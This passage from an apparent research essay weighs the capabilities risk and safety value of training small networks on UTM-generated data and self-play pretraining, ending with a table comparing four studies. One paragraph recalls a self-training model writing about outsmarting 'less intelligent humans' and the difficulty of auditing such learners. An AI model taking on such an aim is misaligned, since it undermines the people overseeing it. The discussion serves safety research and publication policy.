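Publishing a result that another team would soon publish anyway adds capabilities risk only by making the result available sooner. DeepMind's code for generating UTM data has been public since 2024, so a safety researcher who uses it to train another small network gives developers almost nothing they couldn't already produce.

Computing power is hardly a barrier either. The largest self-play learner has 24.4 million parameters, and its training run could use up to 34 billion bytes of data. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per byte, the run would take up to about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 14 hours. Training the generator, calculating rewards and trying different settings all add to this, but many university groups could afford the total. The self-play paper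 came from researchers who worked at universities and research institutes or independently, not at a large AI company.

It is harder to predict when others would have found a new idea. Without the self-play team, others might have taken years to find a reward that works, or might have found a better one within months. Researchers who expect to be only slightly ahead of everyone else can easily be wrong, and when several groups each assume the others will publish anyway, each has an excuse to publish first.

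The safety benefit needs the same scrutiny. Companies have a commercial reason to look for better training data, but little reason to calculate the errors a tiny network makes when a sequence begins in a rare way. Safety researchers are therefore more likely to add something that wouldn't otherwise exist by calculating those errors than by looking for better data.

### How small can the model be?

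Most safety questions about a known prior don't require a network that is good at predicting text. For the exact checks on short programs, researchers could reasonably start with a network of a few million parameters or fewer. If that network already makes large errors after rare openings, they don't need a bigger one to show that such errors occur.

Researchers need to train networks of several sizes to find out whether the error shrinks as networks grow. They can start with the smallest and stop when another size would no longer change the conclusion. They can also choose training settings by the loss on the artificial data, rather than tuning on real data as the self-play team did. This would avoid producing a guide to which settings make artificial data commercially useful.

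In the AIXI Labs thread, a commenter similarly suggested rebuilding MC-AIXI, an early small-scale approximation of the AIXI agent, with a language model that proposes actions and writes programs to define the reward. The commenter thought the result would fall short of superintelligence but be enough to study the safety properties of interest. A member replied that the group already had a name for roughly this idea, MC-AIXI-LLM. Such a system would have all the abilities of the language model inside it, so it would be small only if the researchers chose a small language model.

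The drawback of using small models is that the results may not hold for large ones. AIXI Labs hopes to reduce this problem by starting from a very general theory and testing its predictions on real agents, so that a confirmed prediction is more likely to apply to future systems. No one has yet confirmed such a prediction for UTM data on a large network.

### Does the prior stay fixed?

Switching from a fixed prior to adaptive program search reduces the safety benefit, because an auditor can no longer write down the prior. It also increases the capabilities risk, because the learner gets better at predicting real data.

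According to the self-play paper, its authors made the switch because only a small share of programs are useful to the learner, and which ones are useful changes as the learner improves. Their eventual aim is a form of training in which computing power alone could sustain improvement. Although their networks started from random weights, they suggest that the same procedure might help a model already trained on human data, once natural data becomes expensive or runs out. A developer who did this would have a capable model that chose its own further training data.

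*Absolute Zero*, an earlier post, raised a related question about how alignment researchers should think about a learner that expands its own range of tasks. It discusses a method in which a language model invents tasks for itself and learns to solve them. The post mentions that one model trained this way wrote about outsmarting intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans", and that the method's developers called for continued oversight. That model started from a language model trained on human text, so the remark can't be blamed on the self-chosen tasks alone. But it illustrates why such a model is hard to audit, because no one had written down in advance everything the model would practise.

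A fixed prior doesn't guarantee a low capabilities risk. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich designed a short, explicit prior, but it still produced a network that could learn to predict natural language. In that case, the decision has to depend on the other considerations.

### What do researchers release?

People often worry about releasing the weights of large language models, because anyone who has them can use the model. The networks trained on UTM data are too small for this to matter much, and the method is more valuable than the weights. The self-play paper gives the formula for its reward and describes the rest of the procedure, so withholding the trained weights would give little protection.

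Safety researchers could often publish their findings without revealing a better way to train language models. A table of exact predictions for short programs, or a set of rare openings on which networks tend to fail, would help others test auditing tools but would do little to improve a language model. Results that rank program distributions by how well they prepare a network for real text are more useful to developers.

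Some records are useful for both safety research and capabilities work. The complete log of self-play programs would help an auditor, but anyone else could use it as a ready-made training set. Researchers could give the log to auditors and publish only the auditors' findings. Outsiders would then have to trust those findings or repeat the work themselves, which is the usual drawback of a policy like MIRI's.

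### Four studies compared

The table applies these considerations to four studies. The judgements about what others would have done are estimates.

| Study | Would others have done it? | Size of the networks | Does the prior stay fixed? | What readers can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikulik and colleagues (2020) | Perhaps not, since it had little commercial value | Small LSTMs, enough for the comparison with exact answers | Yes | A way to compare a network with an ideal predictor |
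| Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) | Perhaps later; anyone can repeat it now | Up to 4.7 million parameters; the largest were needed to match the exact predictor | Yes | The method and the code that generates the data |
| Bloem (2025) | Probably, since three other teams published related work in 2026 | About 28 to 430 million parameters, to test transfer to real data | Yes, but the probability of a given sequence is hard to calculate | A way to make training data that helps with real text |
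| *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) | Perhaps later, after a similar search for a reward | Up to 24.4 million parameters, to test transfer to real data | No | The reward and the procedure for finding useful programs |

The work by Mikulik and colleagues has the best balance of benefit and risk. They answered a question about how trained networks compute, used networks no larger than the question required, and gave developers little that would make a model more capable. They also didn't need UTM data.

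The balance of benefit and risk for the DeepMind study has changed since 2024. The team introduced a method that others could develop, and the self-play team later did. Because that has already happened, a safety researcher who runs the public code today would add very little to the risk, and could use the code for the checks on rare openings that the original team didn't make.

Bloem's study is harder to justify as safety research. An auditor can't easily calculate the ideal predictions for his data, and he chose the size of his models to measure progress on real data. He justifies the method by the shortage of training text, so it is fair to treat the study as capabilities research with some scientific interest for people who study generalisation.

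Self-play does worst on these considerations, though its measured effect on capabilities is still small. The self-play paper describes starting from random weights as a controlled scientific experiment and not necessarily the most practical way to train a model. Its proposed next steps include larger models and a more expressive programming language. It also suggests analysing the circuits inside the networks to learn whether the number sequences that the generator discovered cause the improvement on real data. A safety team could do this analysis on the existing small models.

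The same team might want to run the experiment proposed earlier, comparing live self-play with a readable table of probabilities. It would need only networks with 1 million parameters. But if the table worked nearly as well as live self-play, publishing it would also give every developer a way to generate useful training data with little compute and without a second network. The team would have to decide before the experiment whether to release the table or only the measured difference in performance.
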